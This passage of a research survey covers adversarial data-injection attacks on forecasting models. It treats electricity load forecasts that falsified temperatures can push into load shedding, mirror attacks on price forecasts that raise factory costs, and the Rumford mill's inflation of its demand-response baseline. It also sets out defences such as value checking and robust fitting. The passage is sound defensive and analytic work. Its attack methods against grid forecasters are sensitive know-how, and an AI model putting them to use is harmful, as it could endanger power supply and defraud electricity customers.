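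Temperature changes of at most 1°F moved the forecast by more than 500 MW at some hours. Swiss load in the study is usually between 6,500 and 9,500 MW, so that is 5% to 8% of the total, probably far more than a real change of 1°F would cause. The attack exploits an oversensitivity in the network. Changes of up to 5°F moved the forecast by more than 1,200 MW. With changes limited to 4°F, the average error rose from about 1.6% to between 9% and 13%, depending on the network and the method.

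To estimate the damage, the researchers simulated a grid with seven generators. Each day the operator used the forecast plus a 3% reserve to choose which ones would run the next day, when they had to meet the real load. When the attacker raised the forecast, the operator started generators it didn't need. On some days this added four to five times the normal hourly operating cost of $72,000, or roughly $290,000 to $360,000.

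Lowering the forecast did more harm. Over ten weeks with changes of up to 4°F, the operator had to cut off some customers (load shedding) on 27% of days when the attack used the substitute network and 31% when it used queries. This happened because the reserve covers only 200 to 300 MW, while the attack could lower the forecast by more than 1,000 MW.

Chen, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks*, repeated the test on a standard model grid with 14 nodes, each with its own load forecast. The attacker looks for a node near generators or power lines that are close to their limits, then raises or lowers that node's forecast, whichever is more likely to change the operator's plan. If the plan stays the same, the attacker changes the forecast at another node as well.

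Clean forecasts led to no load shedding. With changes of up to 5°F and knowledge of the network, the attacker caused load shedding on more than 100 of 122 days. On more than 40 days, distorting the forecast for a single node was enough. The grid had over 1.5 times the capacity needed for the yearly peak, so the shortages came from generators the operator had left off and from overloaded lines.

Both simulations overstate how often customers would lose power, because they don't let the operator start another generator or import power once the day has begun, as real operators usually can. Both studies model sabotage, since the attacker earns nothing. A change of a few degrees would be hard to spot, because unaltered weather forecasts for the next day are often wrong by that much.

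A purely autoregressive load forecaster has no weather inputs, so the attacker would have to change past load. Suppose the model gives yesterday's load at the same hour a weight of 0.8. Moving the forecast by 500 MW would require changing the recorded load by 625 MW, more than six large paper mills use. An attacker could falsify that much only with access to the operator's own records.

*Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) considers a local grid recovering from a blackout, where the operator reconnects customers according to a plan based on forecast load. If false weather data distort the forecast, the actual load may not fit the plan and the restoration can fail. According to the study, an attacker can learn how a cloud-based forecaster behaves by querying it, without breaking into the operator's network.

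*A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ₀ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) simulates an attack on the training data of a linear regression that predicts electricity load in New England from temperature, the calendar and a trend. The researchers randomly selected up to 80% of the hourly load values in two years of training data and raised or lowered them by random percentages.

This model does not use past load as an input, so each false value appears only once in the regression table, as a value to predict. The forecasts shift in proportion to the tampering. Raising a random 40% of the values by 25% makes the forecasts about 10% too high on average. In two years of hourly data, that means changing about 7,000 values, so the attacker would need lasting control of the database.

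### What a false price forecast costs a factory

Factories that can shift production to cheaper hours rely on forecasts of electricity prices. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (Kortmann and Cramer, 2026) examines how attacks on such forecasts affect a factory's electricity bill. Its neural network predicts the next day's 24 hourly prices on the German market from the previous day's prices and from official forecasts of load, wind and solar power. The factory then plans its production to minimise the predicted cost. It must make the same total amount each day and can store only a limited amount of its product.

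Kortmann and Cramer compared two attacks that assume the attacker has full knowledge of the forecasting network. One pushes the price forecast as far as possible from its original values. The other, the mirror attack, tries to flip the forecast around the day's average price, so that expensive hours look cheap.

The untargeted attack caused two to three times as much forecast error as the mirror attack, but the mirror attack cost the factory more. The factory's total consumption is fixed, so adding the same amount to every hour's forecast raises the predicted cost of every schedule equally. Suppose the true prices for two hours are €50 and €100. If the attacker adds €40 to both forecasts, the factory still buys in the cheaper hour and loses nothing. If the attacker swaps the two forecasts, the factory buys at €100.

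Kortmann and Cramer applied the mirror attack to four real types of plant, using prices from November 2024. The limits in the table are on the change to each input, in units of roughly one standard deviation:

| Plant | Monthly saving from flexible production | Extra cost, limit 0.1 | Extra cost, limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €2,900 | €60,400 |
| Chlorine and caustic soda | €9,000 | €600 | €8,000 |
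| Aluminium | €305,000 | €16,800 | €401,500 |
| Hydrogen | €896,000 | €40,900 | €785,500 |

When changes to the inputs are limited to 0.1, the plants lose between 4% and 7% of their savings. At a limit of 0.5, the aluminium plant would have done better to ignore prices and run steadily. Kortmann and Cramer regard 0.1 as the largest change a person might overlook. They judged this from plots of the altered inputs and did not test an automatic detector, which might catch smaller changes.

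The attack's effect also depended on the season. In summer, solar power makes midday prices so reliably low that the forecast was hard to flip, and the plants kept part of their savings even at 0.5. In winter, the savings fell to around zero. Kortmann and Cramer review earlier studies that also found that the effect varied with conditions. In one, wind power forecasts were easiest to distort when the wind was strong.

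An outsider would gain little from this attack. The hydrogen plant's loss of €40,900 is under 0.6% of its electricity bill for the month, and the money goes to the power companies that sold electricity in the expensive hours. An attacker who owned one of those companies would collect only a fraction of it. Changing the public data at the source would affect every factory that uses the data, but it would also mislead the traders who set the real price, and many more people could notice.

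### A paper mill that raised its own forecast

The 2016 paper by Alfeld and colleagues describes a hypothetical paper mill that changes its electricity use to steer a forecast. A mill in Rumford, Maine, did something very similar in 2007, according to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates US wholesale electricity markets. ISO New England, the region's grid operator, was paying large customers to take less power from the grid when prices were high. It measured each customer's reduction against a baseline, a forecast of what the customer would otherwise have used.

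According to FERC's *Order to Show Cause and Notice of Proposed Penalty* (2012), the initial baseline for each hour between 7 am and 6 pm was the average of the meter readings for that hour on the customer's first five business days in the programme. This is a linear forecast with a weight of 0.2 on each of five past values.

The mill used about 95 MW and generated nearly all of it itself, so it normally took only 5 to 10 MW from the grid. On the five baseline days, it turned its generator down by 30 to 40 MW and bought the difference. The meter readings jumped to between 30 and 45 MW just before 7 am and dropped back just after 6 pm. This was a state attack because the meter accurately recorded power the mill really bought.

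Raising a five-day average by 30 MW takes a total of 150 MW of extra readings for each hour across the five days. The mill could not have added that much in one day, since its whole consumption was only 95 MW. It raised its readings equally on every day, which is also what the formula for the smallest one-time attack gives when all the weights are the same.

The mill then went back to running its generator as usual. New readings would normally have pulled the baseline back down. According to FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013), the operator updated the baseline each day with a weighted average of the old baseline and the latest readings, but skipped any day on which it had accepted a customer's offer to reduce consumption. The mill offered reductions almost every working day at the lowest permitted price, $50 per MWh. Market prices were nearly always higher, so the operator accepted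 the offers and the false baseline stayed in place for six months. A forecaster that refits on a rolling window would eventually drop the false values.

The mill expected to spend $120,000 on extra electricity during the five days. On the first day of the programme, the operator paid $36,193 for a reduction that never happened. The mill's share was 85%, enough to recover its expected costs in four days at that rate. Over six months, the operator paid out $3.34 million, at the expense of electricity customers across New England. The mill received $2.84 million of this, nearly 24 times its expected costs.

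Moving a national load forecast would take a change of hundreds of megawatts, but this forecast covered a single customer, who controlled every value in it. As the attacker, the customer also made money directly from the forecast. Few of the simulated attacks have either advantage.

The operator's own data showed that the mill took far less power than its baseline predicted on almost every working day. Someone checking the residuals would have concluded that the forecast was wrong, but the programme treated the gap as the reduction in demand it was paying for. Managers at the mill repeatedly asked Richard Silkman, the consultant who had proposed the plan, whether it was legitimate, but FERC's staff found that nobody asked the grid operator.

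Rumford settled in March 2013 without admitting or denying the allegations, according to JD Supra's *FERC Orders Civil Penalties and Disgorgement for Manipulation of ISO New England*. It agreed to pay a $10 million penalty and return the $2.84 million it had received. But the company was bankrupt, and FERC's enforcement staff accepted $3.04 million for both, according to Troutman Energy Report's *Rumford Paper Company Settles Market Manipulation Investigation* (2013). Rumford therefore paid only $200,000 more than it had received.

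That greatly affects whether such a scheme is profitable. If the mill had expected to pay the full $10 million when caught, the plan would have been profitable on average only if its chance of being caught was below about 21%. With a $200,000 penalty, it would have been profitable at any chance below about 89%, leaving aside legal costs.

FERC found that Silkman had violated its rules and fined him $1.25 million. He and his firm, which had received $167,000 from the scheme, later agreed to pay $1.475 million over seven years, according to the Portland Press Herald's *Long-running dispute over regional energy market settled* (2020). In 2013, FERC also found that a second Maine paper mill, Lincoln, had inflated its baseline by changing how it ran its generator. FERC's staff put the payments to Lincoln at $379,000.

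Witnesses exposed a related case in Baltimore in September 2010, when they told the regional grid operator that someone had switched on the stadium lights at the Camden Yards baseball park around the time of a grid emergency, according to FERC. Passers-by can see floodlights, unlike a mill turning down its generator. The stadium was in a programme that paid customers to use less power in emergencies. Enerwise, the company that had enrolled it, agreed to pay a $780,000 penalty and return $20,726, according to Mondaq's *Enerwise Global Technologies, Inc.* The settlement concerned how much power the stadium could reliably save.

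A much larger settlement involved Linde, an industrial gas company. According to Utility Dive, the Midwest's grid operator paid Linde's plant for the gap between its baseline and its actual load. Linde and the utility that represented it agreed to pay $66.7 million in total, according to Certrec's *FERC Imposes $66,700,000 in Penalties and Disgorgement on Linde and NIPSCO*. The settlement was for breaking market rules, a broader category than inflating a baseline, so it shows how much money can depend on a baseline but is not evidence of an attack on one.

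The Maine mills case is the closest to a documented attack on a working forecaster. That forecaster was a fixed averaging rule in a programme manual, not a model fitted to data, and the attackers needed no optimisation. Microsoft, by contrast, was not trying to alter a forecast when it ran its heaters in Washington state. The 2025 study of falsified load data mentions a 2018 cyberattack on a major US load-forecasting company but doesn't specify whether the attackers altered any forecasts.

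### Whether it pays to move a price

A trader would have to move the market price to change the inputs in Alfeld and colleagues' natural gas test. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how large the trader's contract is compared with the market.

Suppose a victim agrees to buy N units from the attacker at whatever price its model forecasts, and the model gives the latest price a weight of θ. Moving the market price by one dollar takes purchases of M units. To raise the price by d, the attacker buys Md units at an average of d/2 above the starting price. If the price then returns to its old level, selling the units pushes it down, and the attacker receives an average of d/2 below the starting price. The round trip loses Md², while the contract gains Nθd. The profit is

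Nθd − Md²

which is largest when d = Nθ/(2M), where it equals N²θ²/(4M).

If θ = 0.9 and it takes 10 million units to move the market price by a dollar, the best attack with a contract for 1 million units raises the price by 4.5 cents. The attacker gains $40,500 on the contract and loses $20,250 on the trades. With a contract ten times larger, both amounts are a hundred times larger. If buying and then selling a unit costs 1 cent in total fees, no attack is profitable for a contract of fewer than about 111,000 units. So the attack is mainly a danger to a forecaster who makes large deals in a thin market.

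In many financial markets, the best simple forecast of tomorrow's price is close to today's price, so an attacker who can move the price gains almost nothing extra by misleading a forecasting model. The attacker can make the same gain from a contract that pays out on the price itself. Manipulation of financial benchmarks works this way. From 2012, regulators fined several banks for submitting false interest rates to LIBOR, a benchmark that determined payouts on contracts held by the banks' own traders. This harmed the people on the other side of those contracts, whether or not they used a forecasting model.

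An attacker can profit more from a forecaster that follows trends. If a model predicts that each price change will be half as large as the last one, raising the latest price by 1 raises the next forecast by 1.5 and distant forecasts by nearly 2. The profit depends on the square of the forecast's weight on the latest price, so a contract based on a distant forecast yields roughly four times the profit it would with a weight of 1.

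Company profits are cheaper to shift than market prices because the owner controls the whole series, as the paper mill did. Suppose a buyer forecasts quarterly profits with an AR(1) model that carries 0.8 of any deviation from the average into the next quarter, and pays $1 for each dollar of forecast profit. Moving $1 million of profit from the first quarter after the sale to the last quarter before it raises the total forecast for all later quarters, and so the price, by 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = $4 million, although the company has earned nothing extra. If the owner has to offer a 5% discount to get a customer to order early, the cost is $50,000.

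A real buyer would discount distant profits and might fit the weight to the same figures. Either would change the effect. The buyer's accountants could look for manipulation by comparing order dates with delivery dates, but the clearest sign, an unusually weak quarter after the sale, would appear only after the owner has been paid.

### Web traffic and orders

A website's visitor count is unusually easy to manipulate, because any outsider can add to it by visiting. In Naveiro's advertising case, an advertisement priced at 100 is worth only 76 under the forecast from unmanipulated counts, so a website owner who inflates the count gains at most 24 per advertisement over its true value. That might not cover the cost of running a botnet for one sale.

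The attack could bring in more money if many advertisers base their forecasts on the same count. With 1,000 advertisements, the same false visits could bring in up to 24,000 for the same botnet cost. The risk of discovery also rises, because each advertiser can compare the visitor count with its own sales. The real audience falls short of the forecast if the false visits stop before the advertisement appears, and if they continue, the count matches the forecast but the extra visitors buy nothing.

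Sales records are harder to reach. In Naveiro's supermarket case, the attacker needs an insider or a break-in to falsify the shop's own figures for three weeks, and this makes the shop order only 20 units too few. Some customers who miss out will buy elsewhere, but an attacker who runs one rival shop gets only part of that business while taking all the risk.

An outsider can raise real sales by buying the product, but must pay the full retail price and ends up owning the goods. Placing false orders and cancelling them later is cheaper, especially if cancelling is free. False orders would distort a forecast based on orders but have no direct effect on one based on deliveries, and a seller who compared orders with deliveries would see the many cancellations. A supplier has a stronger motive than a rival, because a shop that forecasts too much demand orders the extra stock from the supplier.

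## How a forecaster can limit the damage

A forecaster can check some of the values it receives, choose a model that reacts less to any one value, use several data sources, keep its model secret, or give suspicious data less weight when fitting the model. Comparing these options is hard because the forecaster rarely knows who might attack or which forecast the attacker wants. Alfeld and colleagues (2017) address this by planning for the worst attack that each defence would still allow.

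### Planning for an unknown attacker

The problem can be modelled as a game in which the forecaster moves first. It publishes its model and its defence, such as a promise to verify Thursday's figure with a third party. The attacker studies both, sees the true values and makes whichever changes best serve its aim among those the defence still permits. The forecaster's loss is the sum of the squared differences between its forecasts from the altered values and its forecasts from the true ones, so ordinary forecast error doesn't count.

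The forecaster knows the limits on the attacker's changes, but not the target or how the attacker weighs missing it against effort. The forecaster can still prepare for every possible target with one calculation, which finds the repulsive attack, the one that pushes the forecasts as far as possible from their original values within those limits. No attacker who stays within the limits can do more damage, whatever the target. An attacker who wants exactly the forecasts that the repulsive attack produces, and doesn't mind the effort, could do that much damage. A forecaster who prepares for the repulsive attack is therefore prepared for the worst damage any attacker could do within the limits.

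For a linear forecaster, changing the observed values by δ shifts the forecasts by Mδ, where M is the matrix that turns values into forecasts. This shift doesn't depend on the true values, so the forecaster can choose a defence before any data arrive.

If the limit applies to the sum of the squared changes, a standard calculation, the singular value decomposition of M, finds the worst attack. With two observed values, the changes whose squares add up to 1 form a circle, and M turns the circle into an ellipse. The worst attack is a point on the circle that M moves to an end of the ellipse's long axis. The distance from the centre to that end is the largest singular value, and its square is the worst loss. If the squares can add up to c² instead of 1, the worst loss is c² times as large.

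The worst case is also easy to calculate for two other combinations of limit and loss. If each change can be at most 1 in absolute value and the loss is the largest absolute shift, the worst case is the largest row sum of the absolute values in M. If the absolute changes can total at most 1 and the loss is the total of the absolute shifts, it is the largest column sum of those values. The 2017 paper swaps the two sums.

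### Which value to check

The paper's example forecasts a stock price. Friday's forecast is 1.5 times Thursday's price minus Wednesday's, and Saturday's is 1.5 times Friday's forecast minus Thursday's price. Substituting the first into the second makes Saturday's forecast 1.25 times Thursday's price minus 1.5 times Wednesday's. The forecaster can verify one of the two prices, and the attacker's squared changes may add up to at most 1:

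| Price checked | Worst attack | Shift in Friday's forecast | Shift in Saturday's forecast | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wednesday −0.68, Thursday +0.74 | +1.78 | +1.94 | 6.92 |
| Wednesday | Thursday +1 | +1.50 | +1.25 | 3.81 |
| Thursday | Wednesday −1 | +1.00 | +1.50 | 3.25 |

Checking Thursday is better and cuts the worst loss by 53%. The rest remains because the attacker responds by putting all the effort into Wednesday.

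Thursday has the larger weight in the one-step rule and is also the most recent day, so that example can't show whether weight or recency matters. The weekly example separates them, because its model gives Monday the larger weight in size (−0.6, against 0.5 for Tuesday). The best day to check is Tuesday, which leaves a worst loss of 0.49, against 0.60 for checking Monday. Monday affects Wednesday's forecast more, but Tuesday has more effect on Thursday's and Friday's.

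Alfeld and colleagues then fitted models of order 5 to about a month of daily prices from each of ten futures markets, including gold, natural gas, rough rice and the Russian ruble. Each model forecast seven days ahead. Verifying the price on the best single day cut the worst loss by between 78% for the ruble and more than 97% for silver. The loss is squared, so the largest combined shift in the forecasts fell by less, about 53% to 83%.

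The last day was the best one to check in all ten markets, and the last price had the largest weight in every model. Suppose a model gives a weight of 0.7 to the last price and 0.2 to the one before. Over seven forecasts, changing the last price by 1 causes a loss of 2.39, and changing the earlier price by 1 causes a loss of 0.13. Checking the last price cuts the worst loss from 2.52 to 0.13, or 95%, because the attacker can then change only the earlier price, which has little weight.

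This does not hold for autoregressive models in general. Alfeld and colleagues drew 10,000 stationary models of order 5 at random. Checking the day with the largest weight was best in about 55% of them, and checking the last day was best in about 49%, compared with 20% for a day picked at random. In about 24% of the models, neither rule found the best day. The two rules picked the same day in about 31% of the models, and that day was nearly always the best one. For models of order 2, they mapped which day was better to check across a grid of weights and found curved boundaries that changed with the number of forecasts. They doubt that any simple rule would always work, but a forecaster with five values can compare the candidates directly with five small matrix calculations.

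Alfeld and colleagues consider only a fixed, published choice of day, and mention that the approach extends to random ones. Suppose the stock forecaster announces that it will check Thursday with a probability of 54% and Wednesday with 46%, and keeps the chosen day secret until the attacker has acted. Every attack that uses the full budget then causes an average loss of 1.75, about half the 3.25 that remains when the forecaster always checks Thursday. An attacker who changes both prices is also certain to be caught. Secrecy adds little in the futures markets, where the last price matters so much that the forecaster should check it nearly every time.

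Checking a value catches only false reports. The Maine paper mill's meter readings would have passed, and so would a futures price that a trader had moved by buying and selling. The futures results are the strongest evidence for checking single values, but settlement prices are public, so false reports of them are unlikely. The method is better suited to a buyer who can audit one quarter of a company's profits, provided the audit covers when customers placed their orders as well as whether the total is right.

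### Choosing a less sensitive model

The forecaster can use the same calculation to compare models instead of checks. They find each model's worst loss and weigh it against the model's accuracy on clean data.

Suppose the true process is an AR(1) with a weight of 0.9, and the forecaster predicts the next seven days with a weight of 0.8. The largest loss an attacker can cause by changing the last value by 1 falls by 48%, from 3.29 to 1.70, while the squared forecast error on clean data rises by about 10%. If the attacker always pushes in the same direction, using 0.8 lowers the average squared error only if the attacker changes the last value by more than about 1.1 standard deviations of the noise at every forecast. If the attacker interferes with one forecast in ten, the change has to exceed about 3.5 standard deviations, and a residual test would usually catch a change that large.

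Several theoretical results show a similar trade-off. *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control* (2019) examines linear filters that estimate a system's state from noisy readings. The Kalman filter was the most accurate and also the most sensitive to a change in the noise. The filter that ignored the readings, much like an autoregressive model with all its weights set to zero, was the least accurate and the most robust.

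Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation*, study an attacker who alters the readings themselves. They find that the trade-off is more severe when the state has little effect on the readings, because a good estimator then has to amplify small signals, including false ones. Their attacker knows the true state, so it can push the estimate further in the direction it is already wrong. For small attacks, the squared error then grows in proportion to the size of the changes instead of their square, so small changes do more harm than the loss function of Alfeld and colleagues implies.

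*Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) works out the best combinations of accuracy and robustness that any algorithm can reach for linear regression with normally distributed inputs, regardless of data or computing power. But according to *Robust Linear Regression* (2023), a forecaster whose model's ordinary error is above a certain level, which depends on the strength of the attack, can gain robustness without giving up more accuracy.

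Shrinking a linear model's weights can make it less sensitive without simulated attacks. An attacker whose changes have a combined size of at most ε can shift a single forecast by at most ε times the size of the weight vector, so training against this attack penalises large weights. Ribeiro and Bach (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, show that adversarial training can be equivalent to ridge regression or the Lasso, two common methods that shrink weights towards zero. These results concern a single prediction from each example. A recursive forecaster multiplies its weights together over several steps, so shrinking them has a larger effect on distant forecasts.

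Whether averaging past values protects a forecaster depends on what limits the attacker's changes. Suppose one model gives the last value a weight of 0.9 and another averages the last five values. If the squared changes can add up to at most 1, the attacker can move the next forecast by up to 0.9 in the first model but only about 0.45 in the second. If the attacker can instead change each value by up to 1, the figures are 0.9 and 1.0, so averaging does slightly worse. The grid operator in New England used a five-day average, which didn't help because the mill could raise all five readings. Averaging helps mainly when the attacker can change only a few of the values.

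### Using several data sources

A forecaster can also collect the same figure from several places. If it takes the median of three independent reports, an attacker has to falsify two of them to control the result. The attacker would then look for a source the reports share, such as one weather station that supplies three forecasting services. None of this helps against a state attack, which changes the quantity being measured, because all honest sources report the altered value.

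A forecaster can also use many sources that each measure something different. *Design of Load Forecast Systems Resilient Against Cyber-Attacks* (Barreto and Koutsoukos, 2019) simulates a local grid with 109 homes and businesses. A neural network predicted the next hour's total load from the last 24 hourly readings of 109 power meters and a thermometer. The attacker was a power producer that gains when the utility buys too little electricity a day ahead and has to buy the rest later at a higher price. It added the same false amount to the readings of every meter it controlled.

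One defence is to forecast from a random selection of the sensors. On average, a forecaster that uses half of them takes in half as many false readings, but the share of its readings that are false stays the same. Random selection therefore helps only if a model with fewer inputs isn't more sensitive to each one.

Barreto and Koutsoukos tested this with three pairs of networks, each network using half of the sensors:

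- Two networks that each predicted the total load, with the forecaster taking the average, did worse under attack than a single network with all the sensors.
- Two networks that each predicted half of the total load also did worse.
- Two networks that each predicted the combined load of their own meters did better under attack, but had a larger error on clean data.

The third design probably works because a false reading can distort only the forecast for customers covered by the network that receives it. In further tests, the networks became harder to attack as each one covered fewer customers, and the design with one network per sensor performed best under attack. The attacker's best response is to spread its false readings evenly over the customer groups, so dividing the forecast limits the damage but doesn't remove it. All this evidence comes from one simulated summer.

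### Keeping the model or the forecasts secret

Hiding the model may inconvenience an attacker only slightly, since a handful of published forecasts reveal a recursive model's weights. An attacker who can query the forecaster learns even more. If the forecaster is linear with p inputs, p + 1 queries are enough to work out the whole matrix M, one at a starting point and one for each input, with only that input raised by 1.

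Even if a forecaster publishes nothing and answers no queries, an attacker can estimate the model's weights from the public history of the series. In the weekly example, each weight estimated from 100 past values would typically be off by about 0.08. Suppose the true weights are 0.5 and −0.6, and the attacker uses estimates of 0.58 and −0.52 to choose the changes to Monday and Tuesday. Those changes would still move Wednesday's forecast 99% as far as the best changes of the same size, although the errors would make it harder to hit an exact target.

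Some attacks work without access to the model. On electricity data, the scaling attack in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* caused about as much error as gradient attacks that had full access to the model and used small to moderate steps. The scaling attack relies on the forecaster being accurate and close to linear.

Secrecy helps more when it covers what the attacker can't work out from data, such as which value the forecaster will check. It can also hide whether an attack is working, because an attacker who never sees the forecasts must infer them from the victim's decisions, which may take days to become visible.

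### Fitting the model so that false values count less

None of these defences stops an attacker from altering the data used to estimate the weights. Statisticians have long studied the related problem of fitting a model to data that contain a few very large errors. One standard measure of how well a method copes is its breakdown point, the largest share of false values it can withstand before its estimates can become useless. Ordinary least squares has a breakdown point of zero, because a single false value can ruin the fit if it is large enough. The Yule-Walker method, which Alfeld and colleagues used for their futures models, has the same weakness because it relies on estimated covariances. According to *Robust estimation in time series with long and short memory properties* (2011), the classical estimate of these covariances has a breakdown point of zero, while the best possible estimate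 reaches 25%.

Robust regression methods often look for bad rows in the regression table and ignore them. This is difficult with a time series because, in a model of order p, one false value appears in p + 1 rows. *Challenges of cellwise outliers* (2023) shows that, for a broad class of these methods, the breakdown point (the share of false values that can make the estimate arbitrarily wrong) is therefore at most 1/(2p + 2). That is 12.5% of the values for order 3 and about 6% for order 7. Differencing the series first, for instance to remove a seasonal pattern, halves this limit.

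The same paper tests this on 1,000 values from an AR(3) model, replacing every seventh value with 10, which is more than five standard deviations from the average. Only 14% of the values are false, but they affect 57% of the rows:

| Method | Estimated weights |
|---|---|
| True weights | 0.50, 0.20, 0.20 |
| Ordinary least squares | 0.11, 0.11, 0.08 |
| Least trimmed squares, which drops the worst-fitting rows | 0.73, 0.02, 0.01 |
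| MM regression, another row-based method | 0.14, 0.14, 0.12 |
| First method that judges each table entry separately | 0.52, 0.21, 0.17 |
| Second method that judges each table entry separately | 0.53, 0.18, 0.19 |

The last two methods keep the good entries in a row that also contains a bad one. A forecaster who suspects a few large falsifications should use such a method, although the evidence here comes from one artificial series with very obvious errors.

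*Efficient and Consistent Robust Time Series Analysis* (Bhatia, Jain and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that tries to undo the errors. The method first clips extreme values, then fits the weights and compares each recorded value with the model's prediction. It treats the blocks of values with the largest gaps as false, subtracts the estimated errors, refits and repeats. It looks for blocks because one false value also distorts the next few predictions. Bhatia and colleagues prove that the estimated weights approach the true ones as the series grows, if the number of false values is at most a constant times n/(d log n), where n is the length of the series and d is the order of the model.

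However, the proof assumes that the positions of the false values don't depend on the data or the noise. An attacker who has seen the series and picks the most damaging days breaks this assumption. The tests don't cover such an attacker either, since they add errors of 10 to 20 at random positions.

Bhatia and colleagues note that errors that feed into later values, as in a state attack, are reputed to harm the fit less than errors that affect only the record. This makes sense because the later values still follow the true rule.

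An attacker who expects a robust fit has little reason to plant a few large errors. The training-time attack of 2019 limits the total size of the changes but not their number, so it can spread small changes over the whole series. If an attacker replays the history under a different rule, every row of the table fits that false rule, and a robust method would learn it.

Comparing the history with a copy stored out of the attacker's reach would expose the replay, since the two records would disagree almost everywhere. The comparison would not catch a company owner who moved real sales from one quarter to another, because both records would contain the same figures.
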